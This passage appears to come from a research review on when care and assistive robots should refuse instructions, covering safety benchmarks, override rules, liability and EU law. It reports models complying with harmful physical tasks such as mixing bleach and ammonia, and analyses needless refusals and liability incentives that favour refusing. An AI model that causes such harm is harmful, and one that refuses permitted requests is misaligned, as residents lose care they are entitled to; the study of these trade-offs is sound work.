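*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025), the successor to ASIMOV, tests parts of this judgment separately. It uses 319 scenarios based on reports from American emergency departments. In one, a three-year-old boy puts a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth, and the robot could tell her. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 picked the most likely injury in 92.3% of scenarios on average. The top models scored only 74% when they had to judge whether a proposed action would reduce or increase the risk. A robot deciding whether to refuse needs this second kind of judgment, because it has to compare what would happen if it complied with what would happen if it didn't.

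The models also did worse with video than with text, with a gap of 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5. In 56% of the videos, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly estimated, to within half a second, the last moment when someone could have prevented the injury. When the models had to point to objects that a robot could safely handle within stated limits, such as a maximum weight, they broke the limits between 38.6% and 75% of the time. According to *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), DeepMind's next robot reasoning model was better than its predecessor at recognising risks and judging when to intervene.

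Robotic guide dogs face simpler hazards, mostly walls and furniture, but they depend on their sensors. In simulation with ideal sensors, the best version of Kim and colleagues' action shield cut collisions from 8.2 per run to 0.04. With noisy sensors, a robot trained with the same setting collided 4.1 times per run, slightly more often than one with no shield. More of its runs were free of collisions, so the remaining runs must have had more collisions each. A less strict setting during training reduced collisions to 1.5 per run. Kim and colleagues did not count needless blocks, so these tests don't measure the rate of false refusals.

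A guide robot can mistake its handler for a hazard. In *See Spot Guide*, Hata, Trikasemsak and colleagues (2024) fitted a handle to Spot, a large four-legged robot that moves away from anything close to its cameras. An early handle was so short that the handler came into the cameras' view on turns, which made the robot move erratically and put the handler in danger. A longer handle solved the problem.

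### Recognising a danger and stopping for it

A robot can recognise a danger when asked about it and still cause the harm. *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve vision-language models that controlled a simulated robot arm at a table. In 91 scenes, following the instruction would cause harm, as when the robot had to close a microwave door with a cat sitting in its path. In twelve other scenes, the instructions were for similar actions but nothing was at risk. The researchers also asked the models whether each harmful instruction was risky, without letting them act. The table gives percentages for seven of the models.

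| Model | Judged risky when asked | Refused while acting | Caused harm | Completed the harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93 | 70 | 26 | 75 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 88 | 66 | 30 | 92 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99 | 58 | 31 | 83 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89 | 55 | 40 | 86 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 96 | 12 | 62 | 69 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 78 | 8 | 60 | 83 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 93 | 21 | 4 | 8 |

(The first column comes from reworded versions of the instructions and the next two from the plain versions. Rewording changed the overall rates of refusal and harm only slightly.)

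Across all twelve models, the robot refused 28.9% of the plain harmful instructions and caused harm in 37.5% of cases. In most of the remaining cases, it failed at the task. Qwen3-VL-235B caused little harm mainly because it could complete very few tasks. The last column doesn't measure false refusals, because a robot that refuses a harmless task and one that drops the object both count as not completing it.

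In about half of the harmful runs, the model's notes included neither the hazard nor the possible victim. Reminding the models that the people and animals in the images were living beings raised refusals from 27.3% to 36.6%. The models seem to have information about many of these dangers but not to use it when working out where to put the gripper.

They did worst on the poisoning tasks, which involved putting a closed medicine bottle or a cleaning product next to food, or within reach of a child or kitten. The models refused 6.7% of these tasks and caused harm in 61.1%. In the scenes with food, a baby lies nearby, so refusing makes sense. But in a care home, the bottle may belong beside the plate because the resident takes her tablets with meals, unless someone at the table has dementia and eats whatever is within reach. A robot that learned to refuse every such request would score well on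 the benchmark but would also refuse to bring residents the medicine they take with meals.

Chang and colleagues also tested vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions directly into movements and cannot refuse in words. One of them, π0.5, received extra training on harmless tasks, none of which taught it when to stop. This training raised the share of safe tasks it could complete from 19% to 39%, but it also raised the share of hazardous runs in which the model caused harm from 19% to 35%.

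The gap between recognizing a danger and refusing to act is just as large on real robots. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet et al., 2026), six models refused 72% of harmful requests sent as text, but when they controlled a real two-armed robot, they refused in 18% of 612 trials. One task was to pour bleach and ammonia into the same cup. Claude Fable 5.1 read both labels in 21 of 22 trials and went ahead in 18 of those 21. Another task was to put a can of compressed air on a burner. Models complied in 174 trials of this task and never mentioned pressure, fire or explosion in any of them. The study had no harmless tasks, so it doesn't show how often these models would refuse needlessly.

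One simple remedy is to ask the model about the instruction before it starts moving. In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, Grover (2026) had GPT-6 Astra control a small robot arm and assigned it three kinds of harmful task, such as putting vitamins in the children's snack bowl. The control program prompted the model only for the next movement and let it give up only if the goal was unachievable. The model refused in none of the 15 trials and completed the harmful task in four. When it was given the same camera images and first asked whether it would carry out the instruction, it declined all 15 harmful instructions and none of 15 harmless ones.

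With so few trials, the model's true detection rate could be as low as 80% and its true rate of false refusals as high as 20%. If 1% of instructions are harmful, the share of its refusals that are warranted could be anywhere from 4% to 100%. Even if the model catches 95% of harmful instructions, a tester would have to give it about 310 harmless ones and see no false refusals to be fairly sure that at least half of its refusals are warranted.

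### What the person means

Calling the nurse worked so well in the first table because the robot recognized when to ask, which current models often fail to do. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) collects 6,069 instructions that a robot should not carry out as given, because they are ambiguous, impossible or based on a false belief about the scene. The best of six models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, held back on 39.0% of them. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 Preview, which Google built for robots, held back on 16.5%.

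When an instruction could refer to several objects, the six models usually picked one, and held back only 2.6% of the time on average. In a bedroom with two pill bottles, a robot that did this when told "bring me my tablets" might bring the wrong ones without considering whether to refuse. GPT-5.4 held back less often at higher reasoning settings, perhaps because it had more time to think of a way to go ahead.

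With explicit guidance and examples added to the prompt, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 held back on 93.6% of a sample of 1,000 tasks, up from 18.2%, and GPT-5.4 Mini on 88.6%, up from 15.4%. But every instruction in the test called for holding back, so a robot that questioned every request would have scored 100%. A resident would probably prefer a model that guesses to one that asks which glass she means when there is only one.

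A robot can also depart from the wording of an instruction in order to do what the person meant, as some guide robots do. Handlers sometimes say "turn left" before they reach the turning, so Kim and colleagues designed their robot to take the next available turn, or to stop if there isn't one. In *From Woofs to Words* (Hayamizu, DeFazio and colleagues, 2026), a handler can tell the robot, "I am thirsty." The robot then offers the kitchen or the water fountain and describes how long each route takes and how many doors it has.

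Hayamizu and colleagues explicitly exclude cases in which the robot disobeys. When seven legally blind people tried the robot, an expert operator controlled its movements for safety. The trial therefore tested how well the robot described its plans and the surroundings, but not whether it would stop a handler at the right moment.

### The person's health and state of mind

Some harmful instructions involve no visible hazard. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) described tasks to four chatbots available in December 2023 and asked whether it was acceptable for a robot to do them. HuggingChat (Llama 2) accepted ten harmful tasks, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) eight, Google's Gemini three and Microsoft's Copilot (GPT-4) one. The only harmful task that all four accepted was taking away people's mobility aids without permission.

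This could easily happen by accident in a care home. A carer tells the robot to tidy the walking frames into a corner, and a resident who can't stand without hers is stuck in her chair until someone notices. Chang and colleagues' scenes cover fire, heat, collisions, electricity, poisoning and damage to property, so a robot could respond correctly in all of them and still leave her stuck. To object, the robot has to know that she depends on the frame and hasn't agreed to its removal.

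The four chatbots are old, and each judged the tasks only once for each form of the question, so the counts are weak evidence about current models. Azeem and colleagues also treat refusing a harmless task as safe, because the robot does nothing. In the threshold model, this means setting K to zero, which is hard to accept for someone who can't fetch things herself.

Information about a person's health can also mislead a robot. In another of their tests, GPT-3.5 had to choose whom to ask to cook dinner or carry a heavy box. It almost always chose a non-disabled person, whether or not the disability affected the task. A robot with the same bias might take a resident's deafness as a reason to doubt her instructions about her tablets.

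Emotions may be even harder to judge. Azeem and colleagues classify sorting people by emotion as impossible, because scientists dispute whether anyone can do it reliably from a fixed set of categories. Three of the four chatbots rated the task feasible. This is a problem for rules such as the one that opens the curtains for a "highly distressed" resident, because the robot may report a confident score for something it can't measure.

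### What the refusal will lead to

A robot can be right about the danger and still be wrong about what its refusal will achieve. Suppose the resident who wants painkillers will get them some other way with probability r, by fetching them herself or asking a visitor. Let K count only the loss of her say and her trust in the robot, which she suffers whether or not she gets the tablets in the end. Refusing is then worth r[(1 − p)B − pH] − K, and the rule becomes

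comply when p ≤ (B + K/(1 − r)) / (B + H).

With B = 1, K = 1 and H = 19, the robot should comply up to a risk of 10% if she has no other way to get the tablets. If the chance that she gets them anyway, r, is 0.5, the limit rises to 15%, and if r is 0.9, it rises to 55%, because refusing still overrides her choice but is less likely to prevent the harm. The limit is higher still if she might fall on the way to the cabinet. A robot that doesn't know r can't work out the right limit, even if it reads the dispenser log perfectly. The safety benchmarks don't help estimate r, because nobody in their scenes reacts to a refusal.

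### From a test to a home

Sun and colleagues' results suggest which tests predict what a robot will do. When the models controlled the position of the robot's grippers, they refused 19% of the time in simulation and 18% on the real robot. Three models that controlled the joints directly refused 31% of the time in simulation and 41% on the real robot. A careful simulation is therefore a fair guide to whether a model will refuse, unlike the text test that gave 72%. High scores on written questions, such as the 92.3% for naming the likeliest injury, may be equally poor predictors of how the same models would act.

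But even an accurate simulation of a kitchen table leaves out most of what matters in care. The robot arm in Chang and colleagues' scenes has no past interactions with anyone and no medical record to consult. Harmful instructions also make up 88% of the scenes, compared with perhaps 1% of instructions in a home. This mix is efficient for finding harmful instructions that the robot fails to catch, but twelve safe scenes are far too few to measure how often it refuses safe ones.

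None of these tests measures refusal in real care. The wheelchair trials by How and colleagues come closer, but the chair only had to detect obstacles, not judge a request for medicine or whisky.

A trial in a care home would be slow. A robot given 50 instructions a day would take 200 days to receive 10,000. With the error rates from the start of this section, a nurse would have to review nearly 1,800 unflagged instructions to find a harmful one. The safest way to begin would be for the robot to record which instructions it would have refused while a carer made the decisions. This would measure missed harms and false refusals without putting anyone at extra risk, but it would not show how residents react to being refused.

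## Who can override a refusal and who is answerable

If nine in ten of a robot's refusals may be mistaken, someone must be able to overturn them. Slavkovik and colleagues think it is irresponsible to build a machine that can refuse people without giving those people the final say in at least some situations. They also insist that the machine give considered reasons.

### From request to challenge

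In one account, the robot puts a request through up to four checks: whether it can do the task, whether the task is safe, whether it breaks a legal, ethical or social norm, and whether it would disrupt more important work. If the request fails a check, the robot refuses and gives its reasons. The person can accept the refusal or challenge it, and a challenge makes the robot deliberate again.

Briggs and Scheutz's robot on the table also changed its mind, but only because the person gave it a new fact. Here a person can win without one, by showing that she has the authority to override and agreeing to take on the liability. If the refusal rests on a norm, she also has to argue her case in a structured dialogue. Whether she can override at all depends on the robot's reason:

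| Reason for refusing | Can the user override it? |
|---|---|
| The robot can't do the task | No |
| Unsafe for the user | Yes |
| Unsafe for the surroundings, including other people | No |
| Unsafe for the robot | In an emergency |
| Unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
| Inefficient | In an emergency |

The second and third rows differ because a user can consent to a risk to herself, but bystanders have no chance to accept or reject a risk she creates for them.

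### Painkillers, a cardiac arrest and a locked door

When the resident asks for painkillers and the robot refuses because a second dose could harm her, under the table's rules, she can insist. Slavkovik and colleagues also discuss a guide dog robot whose handler says "go" as a driver runs a red light. They say the handler should have no power to force the robot, but under the table's rules she would have that power because she is the user.

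One way to reconcile the two is to count an override only once the person has heard the reason for the refusal and had time to consider it. The handler doesn't know about the car, so she hasn't chosen to risk being hit, and there is no time to tell her. The resident can be told about the earlier dose and then decide.

Whether to allow overrides also depends on how severe the harm is. Suppose the robot from the previous section, which flagged 95 harmful and 990 harmless instructions out of 10,000, refuses every instruction it flagged. People override 90% of the mistaken refusals and 20% of the warranted ones, and each override loses 0.5 in delay and annoyance. If each harm loses 19, allowing overrides raises the total utility from 7,730 to 8,715. If each harm loses 99, it lowers the total from 7,330 to 6,795. With these numbers, allowing overrides raises the total only when each harm loses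 less than about 71, so a rule that allows them for every risk to the user is too simple.

The nurse robot that leaves one patient's request for water to attend to another patient's cardiac arrest is an easier case. Slavkovik and colleagues would not let the first patient call it back. But they describe the robot's reason as priority, which would probably count as efficiency under the table and so be open to override in an emergency. The robot decides correctly only if it classifies the refusal by the danger to the second patient. If the first patient is choking, she should be able to reopen the decision because she has given the robot new information, not because she has accepted liability.

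The table is weakest on unlawful orders. In one of the paper's examples, a passenger forces a robot taxi to make an illegal U-turn to reach a hospital sooner. In another, the passenger merely points out that the street is empty. People should plausibly be able to overrule the taxi in the first case, and perhaps even in the second. But suppose a night carer tells a robot to lock a resident in his room because he keeps wandering, and nobody has authorised this. The carer can override the robot if it refuses because the order is illegal, but not if it refuses because the order endangers someone else.

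The same thing happens with the paper's assistant that refuses to send phishing emails. It objects on ethical grounds, so the table lets the user override the refusal, even though the people who would lose their money have not consented. A better table would allow an override only if the broken rule protects the person giving the order or nobody in particular.

### What accepting liability means for a patient

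Slavkovik and colleagues want the person who overrides a refusal to understand what she is doing and accept liability for it. This suits a nurse fairly well, because she has training and an employer and already answers for her decisions about medicine.

Accepting liability suits the resident badly. If the tablets harm her, she can't owe herself compensation, so accepting liability can only mean giving up a claim against the manufacturer or the care home. She would be giving it up in pain, at night, while a machine controls whether she gets her tablets. If she lacks the capacity to make the decision, her acceptance is worth very little. If she has capacity, she is entitled to take the risk anyway, and it is hard to see why she should have to give up her right to compensation to do so.

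Transferring responsibility to the person who overrides a refusal may also make her answerable for a mistake she did not agree to risk. For example, she might accept the risk of a second dose, but the robot then brings tablets of double the strength. A fairer rule would make her answerable only for the risk the robot described. The manufacturer would answer for the wrong tablets, and the care home for leaving nobody on duty whom the robot could call. Applying this rule would require the robot to record the request, the reason it gave for refusing, who overrode the refusal and what it did next.

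Liability rules can also encourage needless refusals. Suppose a type of request injures one person in 1,000 and each injury leads to a claim of €20,000. Complying then costs the manufacturer an average of €20 per request. If the robot refuses and waits for an override, the cost moves to the user, so the manufacturer gains by having it refuse almost everything. If a nurse is liable for overriding a refusal but not for leaving a mistaken one in place, the legally safest course for her is to leave the resident in pain. Any scheme that makes people answerable for overrides should also make someone answerable for needless refusals.

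### When several people give orders

A robot that accepts overrides needs a rule for who is entitled to give them. In *Designing for Caregiving*, all but one of the caregivers who discussed commanding the robot wanted it to follow a hierarchy of authority. One thought a nurse manager should program the robot's priorities, but that it should still respond to the caregivers on shift. The study interviewed only five caregivers and no residents.

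The simplest hierarchy assigns each person an authority level. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) uses this design to test software agents in workplaces, giving each user a role and a level from 1 to 10. When users conflict, the one with the higher level prevails. In a care home, a nurse at level 8 would outrank a resident at level 5 on everything, including what the resident watches on television.

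In *Considerations for End-User Development in the Caregiving Domain*, Stegner, Porfirio and colleagues (2024) suggest permissions that depend on both the person and the task. A resident could change only the tasks that involve her. Caregivers could see every task and block some changes, such as a resident's attempt to cancel a delivery of medicine. This block is less paternalistic than it sounds if it affects only the delivery, because the resident can still decline to take the tablets when the robot brings them. A model that recorded both cancelling the delivery and declining the tablets as "refuses medicine" would wrongly let the caregiver override the resident's decision not to take them.

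A designer could extend this idea by writing down who decides what. The entries below are examples for a resident who has the capacity to make these decisions.

| Subject | Resident | Relative | Nurse | Owner of the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her drinks and daily routine | Decides | Can raise a concern | Can raise a concern | No say |
| Her prescribed medicine | Can decline it | Can raise a concern | Decides what the robot may bring | No say |
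| Who sees her health information | Decides, apart from what her care requires | Sees what she permits | Sees what her care requires | No access |
| Which task the robot does first | Can ask | Can ask | Decides | Sets the defaults |
| Risks to the robot itself | Can ask in an emergency | Can ask in an emergency | Decides in an emergency | Decides otherwise |

An instruction binds the robot only if the speaker has authority over what the instruction concerns, so buying the robot doesn't entitle a daughter to forbid her father's whisky. Some requests will fit two rows, and then the robot has to ask.

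A designer could instead add up everybody's interests. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, study robots that learn several people's preferences and try to maximise the sum of their payoffs. Suppose the whisky is worth 4 to the father, −3 to his daughter and −2 to a nurse who disapproves. The sum is −1, so the robot refuses, even though only the father would drink it. The daughter can also exaggerate how much she objects. Fickinger and colleagues point out that impossibility theorems about voting apply to these games, which suggests that people may act strategically and make their real preferences harder to learn. They explore how far the prospect of losing out by making a bad choice discourages people from misleading the robot, but a daughter who only has to complain would lose almost nothing.

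Even one person's instructions can conflict. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, store each person's permissions and prohibitions separately and settle conflicts by which instruction came first and which is broader. In one example, Karli says, "Do not share my medical records", and later allows the agent to tell her husband about her prescriptions. The later, narrower permission becomes an exception to the ban. If she had given the permission first, the later ban on sharing any records would have cancelled it. A narrow prohibition still applies despite a broader permission, whichever came first. For sensitive matters such as medical records, the agent treats anything she hasn't permitted as forbidden.

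Under these rules, the man who told his robot never to bring a third whisky can cancel that ban by later saying that it may bring a third glass, even if he is confused by then. A general permission to bring whisky would leave the ban in place. To protect his earlier instruction, the model would need a condition on when he can cancel it. The rules also do not settle a conflict between Karli and her nurse, because a designer still has to specify whose permissions the agent checks.

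Some people won't use the authority they have over a robot. In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings*, one resident was reluctant to tell the robot where to go, and another didn't want to burden it. An override that requires a resident to argue with the robot would be of little use to either of them.

### What EU law requires in December 2026

None of the main EU rules for care robots specifies when a robot may refuse an instruction or gives the user a right to overrule a refusal. The rules cover related questions, and most of the relevant duties do not apply yet.

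| Rule | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI Act, human oversight of high-risk systems | Starts on 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Machinery Regulation | Starts on 20 January 2027; the 2006 Machinery Directive applies until then |
| New AI requirements for machinery | The Commission must adopt them so that they apply by 2 August 2028 |
| Revised Product Liability Directive | Covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
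| ISO 13482, safety of personal care robots | Available, but voluntary |

Article 14 of the AI Act requires makers to let people oversee high-risk systems. An overseer must be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, and to halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar. A stop button doesn't help a resident whose robot has refused to act. A court might treat a refusal as an output that the overseer can reverse, but the article doesn't mention refusals. It also gives these powers to the overseer, who in a care home would normally be a member of staff, not the resident.

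In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties and removed machinery from the AI Act's main rules for high-risk systems. Most robots with wheels and arms are probably machinery, so Article 14 will not apply to them directly. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into machinery law. A robot that counts as a medical device stays under the AI Act. A distress detector like the one in the curtain rule probably does too, because emotion recognition is one of the Act's listed high-risk uses.

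The Omnibus also redefines "safety component", a term that helps determine which systems are high-risk. The term now covers any component intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or whose failure would endanger them. Software that refuses a second dose to prevent an overdose seems to qualify. Software that only assists the user or adds convenience is excluded unless its failure would be dangerous. Because the maker determines the intended purpose, it has some room to describe a refusal as a convenience.

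A few duties already apply. According to the law firm Cooley, the requirement to tell people they are dealing with an AI took effect on 2 August 2026. Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned systems that exploit people's age or disability to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban could cover a robot that frightens a resident into dropping a request, but not an ordinary refusal.

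The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, comes closest to requiring a robot to give reasons for a refusal. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) confirms that it starts to apply in January, and IBF Solutions records that a correction moved the date from the 14th to the 20th. Its safety requirements say that machines with self-evolving behaviour must, where relevant, tell their operators what they are going to do and why. People must also be able to correct such a machine at all times to keep it safe. Both duties cover the machine's actions, so the regulation doesn't require a robot to explain why it won't do something. The power to correct the machine is also meant for safety and not to give users the freedom to take risks.

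Product liability law conflicts with transferring liability to a patient. Under the revised directive, a manufacturer must compensate people injured by a defective product even if it wasn't careless, and it can't exclude or limit that liability by contract. The 1985 directive, which still governs products already on the market, has the same ban. A resident who accepts liability on the robot's screen therefore keeps her claim if a defect injures her. A court could still reduce her compensation if she was partly at fault, and overriding the robot after a clear warning might count against her.

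The revised directive explicitly covers software. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider the needs of its intended users and, if the product is meant to prevent damage, whether it failed to do so. The directive compensates death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, among other losses. A needless refusal that leads to a fall could qualify, but a resident who only loses control over how she spends her evening has no claim. In the threshold model, the law makes the manufacturer pay for much of H and very little of K, which favours refusing.

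ISO 13482, published in 2014, covers robots that fetch things, support people's movements or carry them. It requires designers to keep the risk from a robot's wrong decisions to an acceptable level, either by making the decisions more reliable or by limiting their effects. A dangerous refusal could count as a wrong decision. The standard has no rules on when a robot may refuse, what reasons it must give or who may override it.

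### A companion robot already in use

ElliQ, made by Intuition Robotics, is a talking robot for older people who live alone. It looks like a desk lamp beside a screen and can't fetch anything, so its refusals concern information and conversation. It is sold only in the United States, so the EU rules don't apply to it. *Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026) analyses the documents the company wrote to guide ElliQ's design. Two of the paper's seven authors work for the company, one as its chief executive. The analysis covers what the company intends rather than how ElliQ behaves.

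Intuition Robotics' code of ethics, published in *Building responsible AI*, states that "the wishes of the user guide all interactions and decision making." If a caregiver suggests a goal, such as more exercise, the company's robot, ElliQ, puts it to the user and promotes it only if the user agrees. Health professionals can set some goals directly, including medication instructions and appointment reminders, but only if the user has connected ElliQ to those professionals.

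While developing ElliQ, the team discussed whether a caregiver who pays for the robot should have a claim on its data, a question they called the AI's loyalty. They decided that the user controls the data and that ElliQ shares it only with her explicit and specific permission. The buyer therefore has no more authority over the user's information than the owner has in the table above.

ElliQ can't access or manage a user's financial data, even if she asks it to, and an unpublished company document describes other things it would never say or do at her request. According to The Robot Report, a separate layer of software intercepts medical advice and checks for signs of a mental health crisis, and provides scripted resources if it finds them. The published code has no procedure for challenging a refusal.

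According to its FAQ page, ElliQ also needs a user's explicit consent before it tells her main contact about changes such as pain or feeling unwell. It can notify that contact if she asks for help, but it is not an emergency device, and the company tells users to call 911. The older people and carers who discussed Louis wanted his robot to report a fall even if he had told it not to, but the code makes no such exception.

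The company avoids some of the hardest cases by not designing ElliQ for people with severe cognitive impairment. But the code also requires the robot always to act in the user's best interest, a principle the company added in 2026, without specifying what happens when the user's interests and wishes conflict. The closest it comes is stating that the user's wishes should govern unprompted recommendations "when possible".
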